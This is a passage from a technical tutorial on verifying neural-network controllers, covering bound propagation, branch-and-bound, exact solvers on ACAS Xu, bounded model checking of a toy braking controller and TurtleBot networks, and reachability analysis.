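The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues printed for this fails because both of its terms are zero at 0.5, so the network accepts that input. Using $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ instead fixes the problem, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved that verification remains hard for networks with just one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) added a bound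 on the size of the numbers in a counterexample, which the earlier argument lacked.

Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems such as this one require exponential time. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be easier to verify. Even the hard construction is manageable at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that includes 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded as ReLU networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100 problems.

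### Bounding the output

A verifier can instead compute a range that is certain to contain every output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property is proved without considering any case separately.

The cheapest way is to push intervals through the network one operation at a time. For controller A:

- $z = v - 0.1d$ lies between $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies between 0 and 0.65.
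- $v' = v - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies between $0 - 0.65 = -0.65$ and $1 - 0 = 1$.

The result, [−0.65, 1], is correct but too wide to settle either query. To reach −0.65, the craft would have to brake by 0.65 at a speed of 0, but controller A brakes that hard only at a speed of 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two appearances of the speed in the formula for $v'$ as if they could have different values.

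Linear relaxation keeps track of that connection. It encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l) \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and the verifier is free to choose its slope $\alpha$. For controller A, $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.65$, so the upper line has slope $0.65/1.15 = 0.565$. Substituting it gives a lower bound on the next speed:

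$$v' \;\ge\; v - 0.565\,(v - 0.1d + 0.5) \;=\; 0.435v + 0.057d - 0.283.$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the smallest value is −0.085, at $v = 0$ and $d = 3.5$. The lower line gives the upper bound $v' \le v - \alpha(v - 0.1d)$, whose largest value over the starting set is $1 - 0.5\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives 1, which is no better than the interval bound, while $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.5.

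Linear relaxation narrows the range from [−0.65, 1] to [−0.085, 0.5]. This proves that the next speed never exceeds 0.5, but it does not rule out the craft backing away at a speed of up to 0.085.

For a network with several layers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that starts at the output and works back. The verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then multiplies through by the layer's weights, which gives a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, so the verifier first finds those ranges by applying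 the same procedure to the earlier layers. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient in training.

This method is called CROWN, and the version that also tunes the slopes is called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that in all such methods, tighter bounds take longer to compute, and straight lines fit a curve less well as the input set grows.

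### Splitting what remains uncertain

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem and bounds each part separately. The verifier discards the parts it has proved and divides the others again.

One option is to split a neuron into its two states. For controller A there is only one to split:

- **Active:** $v' = 0.1d$, which lies between 0.35 and 0.5.
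- **Inactive:** $v' = v$, and since $z \le 0$, also $v \le 0.1d$. The next speed therefore lies between 0 and 0.5.

Together the two cases give the exact range, [0, 0.5]. The craft never backs away after one step, and the second query is unsatisfiable too.

The inactive case depends on using the condition $v \le 0.1d$. A verifier that looked only at the original ranges would conclude that $v' = v$ can be as high as 1. The condition can enter the bound as a penalty term. Since $0.1d - v$ is never negative in this case, adding any positive multiple of it to $v$ can only raise the result:

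$$v' = v \;\le\; v + \beta\,(0.1d - v) \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $0.1d$, which is at most 0.5. The tool α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes α and the multipliers β, both of which it sets automatically.

The other option is to split the inputs, which works for any activation function. Suppose the verifier halves the speed range of controller A. For speeds from 0.5 to 1, the ReLU is always active and the range is exact. For speeds from 0 to 0.5, the lower bound rises from −0.085 to −0.035, which is still negative, so the verifier halves that part again. From 0 to 0.25, the ReLU is always inactive, and from 0.25 to 0.5, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.19. These three pieces are enough to prove that the next speed is never negative.

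To choose which input to split, Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of each input's range by its coefficient in the linear bound and picks the input with the largest product. Here the products are 0.435 for the speed and 0.085 for the distance, so the rule splits the speed. This works better than splitting the input with the widest range, which is the distance. Halving the distance gives lower bounds of −0.045 and −0.040 and leaves both halves unproved. Li and colleagues add that their rule usually helps, but not always.

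α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, because finding one ends the run. It starts from many inputs at once and follows the gradient from each towards a violation. If that fails, it computes bounds once for the whole input set before splitting the problem into pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

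Results from the 2026 competition show roughly how much splitting contributes. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. On 186 queries about an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. Another entry, Agate, splits its inputs but uses only interval bounds, and it proved 85. Agate is an early implementation, so its interval bounds may not account for the whole gap between it and α,β-CROWN.

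### Exact solvers and the aircraft networks

Those queries come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was the field's first realistic test. Its designers had precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six layers with a total of 300 ReLUs. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and it scores five options: stay on course, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

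Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to verify the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programming, which starts from a trial solution and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't match the ReLU function.

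For example, in a simplified run on controller A, the query requires a next speed of at least 0.45. The trial solution starts at $d = 3.5$ and $v = 0$, with no braking, so the next speed is 0.

1. The next speed is too low, so the solver raises $v$ to 0.45.
2. The ReLU's input is now $0.45 - 0.35 = 0.1$, but its output is still 0. The solver sets the output to 0.1, and the next speed falls to 0.35.
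3. The next speed is too low again, so the solver raises $d$ to 4.5. The ReLU's input and output are now both 0 and the next speed is 0.45.

Every constraint holds, so $d = 4.5$, $v = 0.45$ is a solution, and the solver found it without checking the two states of the ReLU separately. If the query requires a next speed of at least 0.6, no sequence of repairs can succeed. After five repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex splits it into its two states. The next speed is at most 0.5 in both states, so the query is unsatisfiable.

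Postponing the splits in this way made many of them unnecessary. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds fixed the state of all the others. Splits could nest up to 300 deep, but for each safety property that Reluplex settled, the greatest depth averaged between 21 and 69 across the networks. Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

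The ten safety properties were harder. The first required that, when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, the score for staying on course remain below a threshold (a low score marks good advice). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found a fault in one network. After advising a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation between the aircraft, the network should have repeated that advice or cleared the aircraft to stay on course, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour it ruled out was acceptable.

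Reluplex's authors later developed Marabou, a more general framework for the same kind of query. Other exact solvers hand the problem to commercial optimisation software. Kouvaros and colleagues use one called Venus, which gives each uncertain ReLU a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ is the ReLU's input and $r$ its output, the constraints are

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,\delta, \qquad r \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

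The constraints force $r = 0$ when $\delta = 0$ and $r = z$ when $\delta = 1$. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, they reduce to the upper line of the linear relaxation, so the exact and approximate methods are closely related.

Venus took less than half a second on average to check a decision by Boeing's landing assistant, a network with two layers of 128 ReLUs that estimates the probability of a collision on the runway. The aircraft abandons its landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. The researchers took 50 situations in which the network correctly predicted a collision and checked whether small changes to the inputs could bring the estimate below that threshold. Small changes could do so in two cases, and larger changes in five. Venus does not support the sigmoid function that converts the network's output into a probability. However, the sigmoid always increases and reaches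 0.75 when its input is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so Venus can check whether that input can fall below $\ln 3$ instead. On a much larger image network with about 100,000 neurons, Venus reached its two-hour limit on 12 of 20 queries at a moderate level of disturbance.

### What verifiers can handle now

In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and many queries took only a few seconds. They included the one property that Reluplex had failed to settle, which applies to a single network. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, since all three tools use graphics processors.

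The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, performed on some of those sets.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Main activation | Queries settled |
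|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller with stability certificate | 275 | 6 | ReLU | 80 of 80 |
| Control tasks with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | ReLU | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Softmax | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Sign | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | ReLU | 177 of 200 |
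| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | ReLU | 18 of 18 |

The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG-16 and only 62% of those about the transformers. Some of the VGG-16 queries let just one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons in a known state. One benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose state is uncertain, and this change alone makes the property harder to verify.

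The size of the input set matters just as much. Katz and colleagues tested whether small disturbances around a given input could change an ACAS Xu network's advice. For one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to rule out a change for disturbances of up to 0.01, and about four hours for disturbances of up to 0.1. Covering a controller's whole operating range means checking a large input set, which is hard, but the range of a controller with six inputs is much easier to split into smaller pieces than that of an image with thousands.

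Most verifiers work best with ReLU, and some support only ReLU. The α,β-CROWN tool also accepts smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid, along with sines, cosines and products, so a query can include the physics of a spacecraft. Splitting a neuron with a smooth activation tightens the bounds but never makes them exact, because a smooth curve, unlike ReLU, does not divide into two straight pieces. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) encloses tanh between curves instead of lines, which fits it more closely. The sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1, remains difficult. On the traffic-sign queries, α,β-CROWN settled 36, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

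Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Agate had 955 wrong answers, which its author attributes mainly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none.

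Rounding is a subtler source of error. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the network and most verifiers round every number. A result very close to the limit can therefore depend on which software runs the network. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Some of the tools' mistakes may also go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while no other tool reported more than 123. That benchmark is unlikely to reveal false proofs, because its designers removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

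Network size rarely makes it hard to check a single decision of a controller in a satellite or small robot. The Particle World networks, for example, are far smaller than those of ACAS Xu.

### Where repeated decisions lead

The ACAS Xu proofs show that a network gives certain advice in certain situations, but not that two aircraft will not collide if a pilot or autopilot follows the advice. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. Answering it requires modeling how both aircraft move and what the network advises as the situation changes.

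An engineer can chain one-step checks by using the range of next states from one step as the input set for the next. The method is sound, but Everett warns that any looseness in the bounds compounds over time, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. Tools such as CLIPPER extend branch-and-bound to the closed loop to limit this growth.

Controller B shows that a one-step proof can mean very little. The controller's specification requires it to brake whenever the speed exceeds half the distance. This never happens in the starting set, where half the distance is at least 1.75 and the speed is at most 1, so a proof over that set would hold only because the condition applies to no inputs. An engineer who noticed this would widen the set to include every distance from 0 to 5. The condition then applies to some inputs, and the proof shows that the controller brakes on all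 of them. Whenever $v > 0.5d$, it outputs $-(v - 0.5d)$, which is negative and exactly enough to bring the next speed down to half the current distance.

A one-step collision check also succeeds, because the craft starts at least 3.5 from the wall and moves at most 1 in the first step. Controller B therefore meets its specification at every decision, but from some permitted starts it still hits the wall a few steps later.

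## Searching for a failure within a fixed number of steps

Controller B passes every check of a single decision but still hits the wall, so finding its fault means following several decisions in a row. Bounded model checking does this by encoding a run of $k$ steps as one solver query. The method began in 1999 as a way to find errors in digital circuits (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, *Bounded Model Checking*, 2003). Within about three years, most large chip companies had adopted it alongside their older tools. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, applied it to networks trained by reinforcement learning, using a tool called whiRL. Their controllers managed internet traffic, video streams and computing jobs, but the same kind of query works for robots and spacecraft.

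### One query for a whole run

A query about one decision contains one copy of the network. A query about $k$ steps contains $k$ copies of the network and $k$ copies of the equations of motion, and constraints tie the state that leaves each copy to the input of the next. The solver searches for a sequence of states that meets three conditions:

$$x_0 \in X_0, \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, k-1, \qquad x_t \in U \ \text{ for some } t \le k.$$

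The run must start in a permitted state, each later state must follow from the previous one, and at least one state must be unsafe. Because the controller and the model are deterministic, the initial state $x_0$ determines the rest of the run, so the solver only has to search over $x_0$. The formulation by Akinwande and colleagues also includes a set of allowed disturbances, so the solver searches over those too, including the worst ones.

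If the solver finds such a sequence, the engineer has a complete run from the initial state to the failure. If the solver proves that none exists, no run from $X_0$ fails within $k$ steps, but one may still fail at step $k+1$. For this reason Biere and colleagues value the method mainly for finding errors. The usual procedure starts with a small $k$ and raises it until the solver finds a failure, reaches the intended horizon or runs out of time. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a pair of tools for verifying and training controllers. The verifier automates this procedure, starting at $k = 1$ and making new copies of the network and the property at each depth.

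The links between copies must take a form the solver accepts, which for many network verifiers means weighted sums, maxima and comparisons. The docking benchmark meets this requirement because, with constant thrust over one second, the next position and velocity are weighted sums of the current ones and the thrusts. Each link is therefore four linear equations.

Other environments react in ways that nobody can write down exactly. For these, Eliyahu and colleagues make the link allow every transition that can happen and possibly some that cannot. A proof with this link is still sound, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it contains a transition that could never occur.

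### Controller B at three steps and at four

Controller B brakes only when the speed exceeds half the distance to the wall. With $k = 3$, the solver has to decide whether any start with $d$ between 3.5 and 5 and $v$ between 0 and 1 leads to $d \le 0$ within three steps. The controller's ReLU is inactive at the first decision, whatever the start. At the second decision the ReLU's input is $v_0 - 0.5(d_0 - v_0) = 1.5v_0 - 0.5d_0$, which is at most −0.25, so it is inactive again. The speed therefore stays at $v_0$ for three steps, and

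$$d_3 = d_0 - 3v_0 \ge 3.5 - 3 = 0.5.$$

No run reaches the wall, and the three-step property holds.

With $k = 4$, the third decision matters too. Its ReLU has the input $2v_0 - 0.5d_0$, which lies between −2.5 and 0.25, so the solver splits it into two cases. In the inactive case the craft keeps its speed and $d_4 = d_0 - 4v_0$. In the active case it brakes and $d_4 = 0.5d_0 - 2v_0$. The ReLU is active when $2v_0 > 0.5d_0$, and that is also the condition for $d_4$ to be negative, so every craft that brakes at the third decision hits the wall at the next step. The start $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$ is one example:

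| Step | Distance | Speed | Speed at which B starts to brake | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | | |

The craft collides by step 4 if and only if $v_0 \ge d_0/4$. About 2.1% of the starting set meets this condition, so 100 random test runs of four steps each would have a 12% chance of missing the collision. The same query on controller A has no solution. The craft's closest approach in four steps under that controller is 1.685, also from the start $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$.

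### Runs that never arrive

A finite run can refute a liveness property if the run closes into a loop. The loop query keeps the first two conditions and replaces the unsafe state with two others:

$$x_t \notin G \ \text{ for every } t \le k, \qquad x_k = x_j \ \text{ for some } j < k.$$

The query looks for a sequence of states in which none is in the goal region $G$ and the last repeats an earlier one, as when the TurtleBot turns endlessly. In the approach example, where the goal is to come within a distance of 1, the query finds a loop at $k = 1$ for either controller, because a craft with no speed stays where it is.

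The query misses the start $d = 5$, $v = 0.01$, because the craft creeps forward and never returns to an earlier state. It would also miss a robot circling a pillar in a slowly widening spiral. Eliyahu and colleagues met a similar problem in Pensieve, a network that picks the resolution of streamed video. One of its inputs, the number of pieces of video left to play, falls at every step, so no state can repeat. A spacecraft model that tracks the remaining propellant has the same problem whenever the thrusters fire.

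For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues drop the requirement that a state repeat and search for a run that stays outside the goal region throughout a chosen stretch of steps. For every $k$ from 2 to 8, the solver found a run in which Pensieve's network streamed an entire short video at the lowest resolution although every download was fast. This query in effect checks a deadline, so a counterexample shows only that the system can miss that deadline.

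### Why deeper searches cost more

Each extra step adds another copy of the network. For a network with $n$ ReLUs, the maximum number of cases rises from $2^n$ for one decision to $2^{kn}$ for $k$ decisions. With 32 ReLUs and twelve decisions, the maximum is about $4 \times 10^{115}$.

Bounds rule out most of these cases in practice, as they did for controller B, but the growth is still steep. Eliyahu and colleagues measured it on Aurora, a network with 48 hidden neurons that sets how fast a computer sends data. They searched for loops in which Aurora kept losing many data packets and never slowed down. The queries took seconds up to $k = 3$, minutes for $k = 4$ to $6$, and hours for $k = 7$ and $8$. At $k = 9$ and $10$, the solver reached its 24-hour limit. Newer verifiers are much faster on single decisions and would probably get further, but the number of cases still multiplies with each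 step. Circuit designers could typically search 60 to 80 steps in 2003, because each step of a circuit involves only true and false values.

The engineer can reduce the cost in several ways:

- **Smaller networks.** The TurtleBot team used layers of 16 neurons where an earlier design had 64. Mandal, Newell and colleagues cut the two hidden layers of a docking controller from 256 neurons each to 20, which reduces ten copies from 5,120 hidden neurons to 400. They also shrank the starting region for training from a radius of 150 metres to 5, so the smaller network had an easier job.
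- **Shared inputs.** Aurora's input is a history of its last ten observations, and consecutive inputs have nine of them in common. Adding this as a constraint leaves the solver far fewer combinations to try.
- **Fewer inputs.** Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present whiRL 2.0, which lets the user drop inputs that seem irrelevant to the property. If the property holds whatever values those inputs take, it holds for the original system. A counterexample may be spurious, and the tool then has to solve the full query. The new version also includes k-induction, a method for proving properties without a time limit.
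- **Reusing earlier steps.** *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) computes the exact set of outputs after each step and starts the next step from it. On three small controllers, this could be much faster than giving the solver Reluplex a new copy of the network for every step.

### How many steps to search

One of those three controllers balanced a pendulum, and the search found its first failure at step 51, after about 30 minutes. A search limited to 50 steps would have found no failure. The right number of steps depends on how long a bad decision takes to cause a failure, which the engineer can usually estimate before running any query.

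A search for a collision must cover at least the time to impact. In the approach example, the fastest craft covers 1 unit per step and the nearest start is 3.5 units from the wall, so no craft can hit the wall before step 4. A three-step search would pass any controller that does not speed up the craft, including one that never brakes. Running the query on a controller that should fail therefore also reveals when the search covers too few steps.

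In the docking benchmark, a craft that starts 100 metres from the chief at 0.4 m/s takes 250 seconds to hit it if it never brakes. With one command per second, a search from that start needs at least 250 copies of the network to find the collision. At 0.4 m/s, full thrust along one axis stops the craft in about 5 seconds and 1 metre, so the engineer can instead start the search 1 to 3 metres from the chief, where eight steps are enough to reveal a controller that fails to brake. But the speed limit at those distances is only about 0.2 m/s. A good controller may never arrive there at 0.4 m/s, so the search may find failures that could not happen in a real approach.

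To check that a robot or satellite reaches its goal, the search must include enough steps to cover the whole manoeuvre, such as the TurtleBot's 12 turns or the minimum of 341 seconds for docking from 100 metres. A satellite operator may also want the search to cover the time without radio contact, when nobody can intervene. InnoCube's passes last at most 12 minutes and its orbit takes about an hour and a half, so each gap lasts at least 78 minutes, or about 4,700 commands. Covering that gap would require a search hundreds of times deeper than those that took hours on Aurora.

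For a finite system such as a digital circuit, there is always a number of steps after which a search that has found no failure proves that none can occur later. Biere and colleagues call this number the completeness threshold. For a simple safety property, it is the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state, and it can be too large to compute. Systems with continuous states may have no such threshold. In the approach example, a craft with starting speed $v$ needs at least $3.5/v$ steps to reach the wall, and this number grows without limit as $v$ shrinks.

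### What the TurtleBot queries found

The study of the TurtleBot 3 by Amir and colleagues is the fullest account of such searches on a commercially available robot. The network receives seven laser distances of up to one metre, plus the angle and distance to the target. Two layers of 16 ReLUs turn these nine inputs into a score for each of the robot's three moves. A forward move covers 5 centimetres.

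The researchers trained the networks in a simulator with three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term reward of each move, while Reinforce adjusts the probability of each move directly. PPO also adjusts probabilities, but it limits how much each update can change the network and uses a second network to estimate future reward. The researchers ran each algorithm from 52 random seeds and kept five networks from each seed, saved at different points in training. This produced the 780 networks, 260 per algorithm, all with success rates of at least 96%. Because Reinforce and PPO learn probabilities, the researchers made those networks deterministic by always taking the highest-scoring move.

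The six checks, three for collisions and three for loops, produced 4,680 queries for the solver Marabou. In the check for an obstacle straight ahead, the front laser reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 metres and all the others are at least 0.2 metres. The laser sits at the centre of the robot, so a reading of 0.135 means the obstacle is touching the body, and a reading of 0.185 leaves a gap the length of one forward move. If the network outputs a forward move, the robot collides within two steps.

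The table gives the number of networks that failed each check. Where the solver did not finish checking all 260 networks, the second number is how many it finished.

| Check | Decisions | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead on the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead on the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
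| Endless left turns | 12 | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right turns | 12 | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Only 28 networks passed all three collision checks: 24 trained with PPO, four with Reinforce and none with DDQN. The loop checks eliminated all but two of them, both trained with PPO. However, networks trained with PPO fell into the alternating loop more often than those trained with Reinforce. Of the 125 endless turns that the solver found in the Reinforce networks, 120 were to the right.

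One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries a few hours. The solver did not answer 451 of the 1,560 twelve-step queries within the 12-hour limit, including more than half of DDQN's. The study's figure of 44.8% for DDQN's endless turns is therefore a share of only the answered queries and may not hold for the rest.

A pass in this table is weaker than a proof of safety. The algorithms produce scores on different scales, so to compare them fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the forward score beat the others by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the winning margin in 75% of ordinary decisions. A network that passed could therefore still steer the robot into an obstacle by choosing forward by a smaller margin. The failures they found are real, and removing the margin could only have added more. An engineer who wanted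 to deploy one of the two networks that passed would have to repeat the queries with the margin set to zero.

To measure a network's caution, the researchers fixed the distance to an obstacle in front of the robot and had the solver search for any input at that distance for which the network would still move forward. They repeated this at different distances, halving the range each time to narrow down the limit. One of the two remaining networks would sometimes move forward with an obstacle slightly over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres. A robot that stops 0.88 metres short of every obstacle in its path may be unable to reach a target in front of a wall.

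Amir and colleagues also compared the five networks from each seed to see whether longer training preserves good behaviour. They found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which an earlier network passed one of the endless-turn checks and a later one failed it, although the success rates stayed high throughout. A result for one version of a network therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

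The team compared the solver with a gradient attack, a search that needs less computation. The attack starts from one input and changes it in small steps, each time in the direction that most raises the score of the wrong move. With 40 steps per query, it found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision failures that the solver found. It found 88% of the failures for Reinforce, but only 53% for DDQN and 58% for PPO. The attack alone would make DDQN look far safer than Reinforce, with 405 failures against 671, but the solver found almost the same number for each, 765 for DDQN and 761 for Reinforce.

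The attack started from only one point per query, the centre of the permitted range. A search from many points, like the one that α,β-CROWN runs first, would probably have found more failures.

The researchers then ran networks on a real TurtleBot and saw the unwanted behaviour that the solver had predicted. This confirms that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but the researchers published the trials as a short video, not a table of results, so readers can't tell how often the failures occur.

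### Whether the failure can really happen

An engineer who receives a counterexample should first replay it in the simulator. This takes seconds and catches mistakes in the query, such as a wrong unit or a missing limit on thrust. If the simulated run does not fail, the query does not match the simulator, and the engineer has to find out which is wrong. If it fails, the engineer still has to judge whether the real machine could ever be in that starting state.

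Many engineers object that verifiers return sensor readings that no real room would produce. The solver chooses each laser distance independently within its range, but in a real room neighbouring distances are related because of the walls and furniture. A counterexample might combine seven readings that look like noise.

The objection is weaker than it sounds for the TurtleBot. Its seven beams leave the robot in different directions, so a thin post at the right distance along each beam would produce any combination of readings. Twelve posts in a circle would produce the readings for the endless turns. Ordinary obstacles are enough for the collision checks. At a distance of 16 centimetres, the beams on either side of the front one are about 18 centimetres apart, so a table leg or a small box can block the front beam without blocking those two. A flat wall 18 centimetres ahead also meets the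 conditions of the check. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map has to cope with any arrangement of obstacles.

This shows that the readings are possible, not that they are common. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) propose measuring how much of the input region leads to a violation. They warn that this share is not the probability of a failure in use, because some inputs occur far more often than others, but it is useful for ranking networks with similar rewards. They estimate the share by sampling. On ACAS Xu, this was about five times as fast as a formal verifier and had an error below 1%, but sampling doesn't provide a formal guarantee. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) now treats probabilistic methods and methods that enumerate inputs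 as separate families, alongside single-step and multi-step checks.

Experience also counts against dismissing odd inputs, because all five Particle World controllers in which the verifier found unsafe inputs later collided.

The objection is stronger when the inputs depend on each other by definition. Software often describes a satellite's orientation with four numbers whose squares add up to 1. If the solver can choose the four numbers freely, it may return a combination that is not an orientation. Adding the missing relation to the query would fix this, but many network verifiers cannot handle squares. Eliyahu and colleagues had the same difficulty with Pensieve, whose inputs include both download times and download speeds, and avoided it by holding one of the two fixed. They recommend avoiding redundant inputs when designing the network.

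Each added constraint needs its own justification, because excluding a realistic sensor reading can make the search miss a crash. The only risk of keeping unrealistic readings in the query is a false alarm. For example, if the engineer rules out narrow obstacles because the test arena has none, the result no longer covers a room with chairs.

### Rejecting, retraining or narrowing the limits

If the failure can happen, the simplest response is to reject the network and take another. Amir and colleagues used their queries to filter a large pool of candidates this way. Training more networks is easy for a small robot, and the pool has to be large if only two in 780 pass.

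Retraining is the alternative. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training data, or treating them as a sign that training stopped too soon. Their experiments give little support to the second idea. They ran their queries after each of seven rounds of training for Aurora. The properties that the finished network satisfied already held after the first round, and the others did not hold after any round. The researchers suspect that the reward was responsible, because it punished some failures heavily and others hardly at all. If so, the engineer has to change the reward, not just train for longer. Retraining can also break properties that held before, so the engineer has to repeat every query afterwards.

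The engineer can also keep the network and add a rule that overrides it in the situations the counterexample revealed, much as the shield did in Particle World. The model should then include the rule, because otherwise the check doesn't cover what happens after the network regains control. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that whiRL could check the network and its override rules together if the user writes the rules into the links between copies of the network.

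The last option is to narrow the permitted starting states to exclude the failing ones. Controller B shows how this can go wrong. The counterexample started at a speed of 1, so an engineer might limit the starting speed to 0.5. The queries for four, five and six steps then pass, but at step 7, a craft that started at $d = 3.5$ and $v = 0.5$ reaches the wall.

Lower limits only postpone the collision. Controller B does nothing until the speed exceeds half the distance, and by then braking takes effect too late. Only craft that start at rest avoid the wall. Any craft that starts with speed $v_0 > 0$ hits it at the first step $t$ for which $t\,v_0 \ge d_0$, the same step as if it had no brakes. The share of the original starting set that fails rises from 2.1% within four steps to 15% within five, 57.5% within ten and 79% within twenty.

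## Enclosing every state the system can reach within the horizon

Searching for a failing run takes much more computation as the horizon grows, because every extra step multiplies the number of cases. Reachability analysis follows one set of states instead. It begins with the whole starting set, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this from the new set until it reaches the horizon. Each step takes roughly the same amount of computation, so fifty steps take about fifty times as much as one. The method loses precision because each computed set is usually somewhat too large, and the next step starts from that enlarged set.

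### From one set to the next

Let $\hat X_t$ be the computed set at step $t$. Each step has three parts:

1. Bound the network's commands for all states in $\hat X_t$, using the same methods that check a single decision.
2. Apply the equations of motion to those states and commands, and enclose the results in a new set $\hat X_{t+1}$.
3. Compare the new set with the unsafe region and the goal.

The sets must satisfy

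$$\hat X_0 \supseteq X_0, \qquad \hat X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \hat X_t \,\}.$$

The first condition ensures that $\hat X_0$ contains every starting state, and the second extends this one step at a time, so every state the system can reach within the horizon lies inside one of the sets. If no set touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe up to the horizon. If one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal region, every run reaches the goal by that step.

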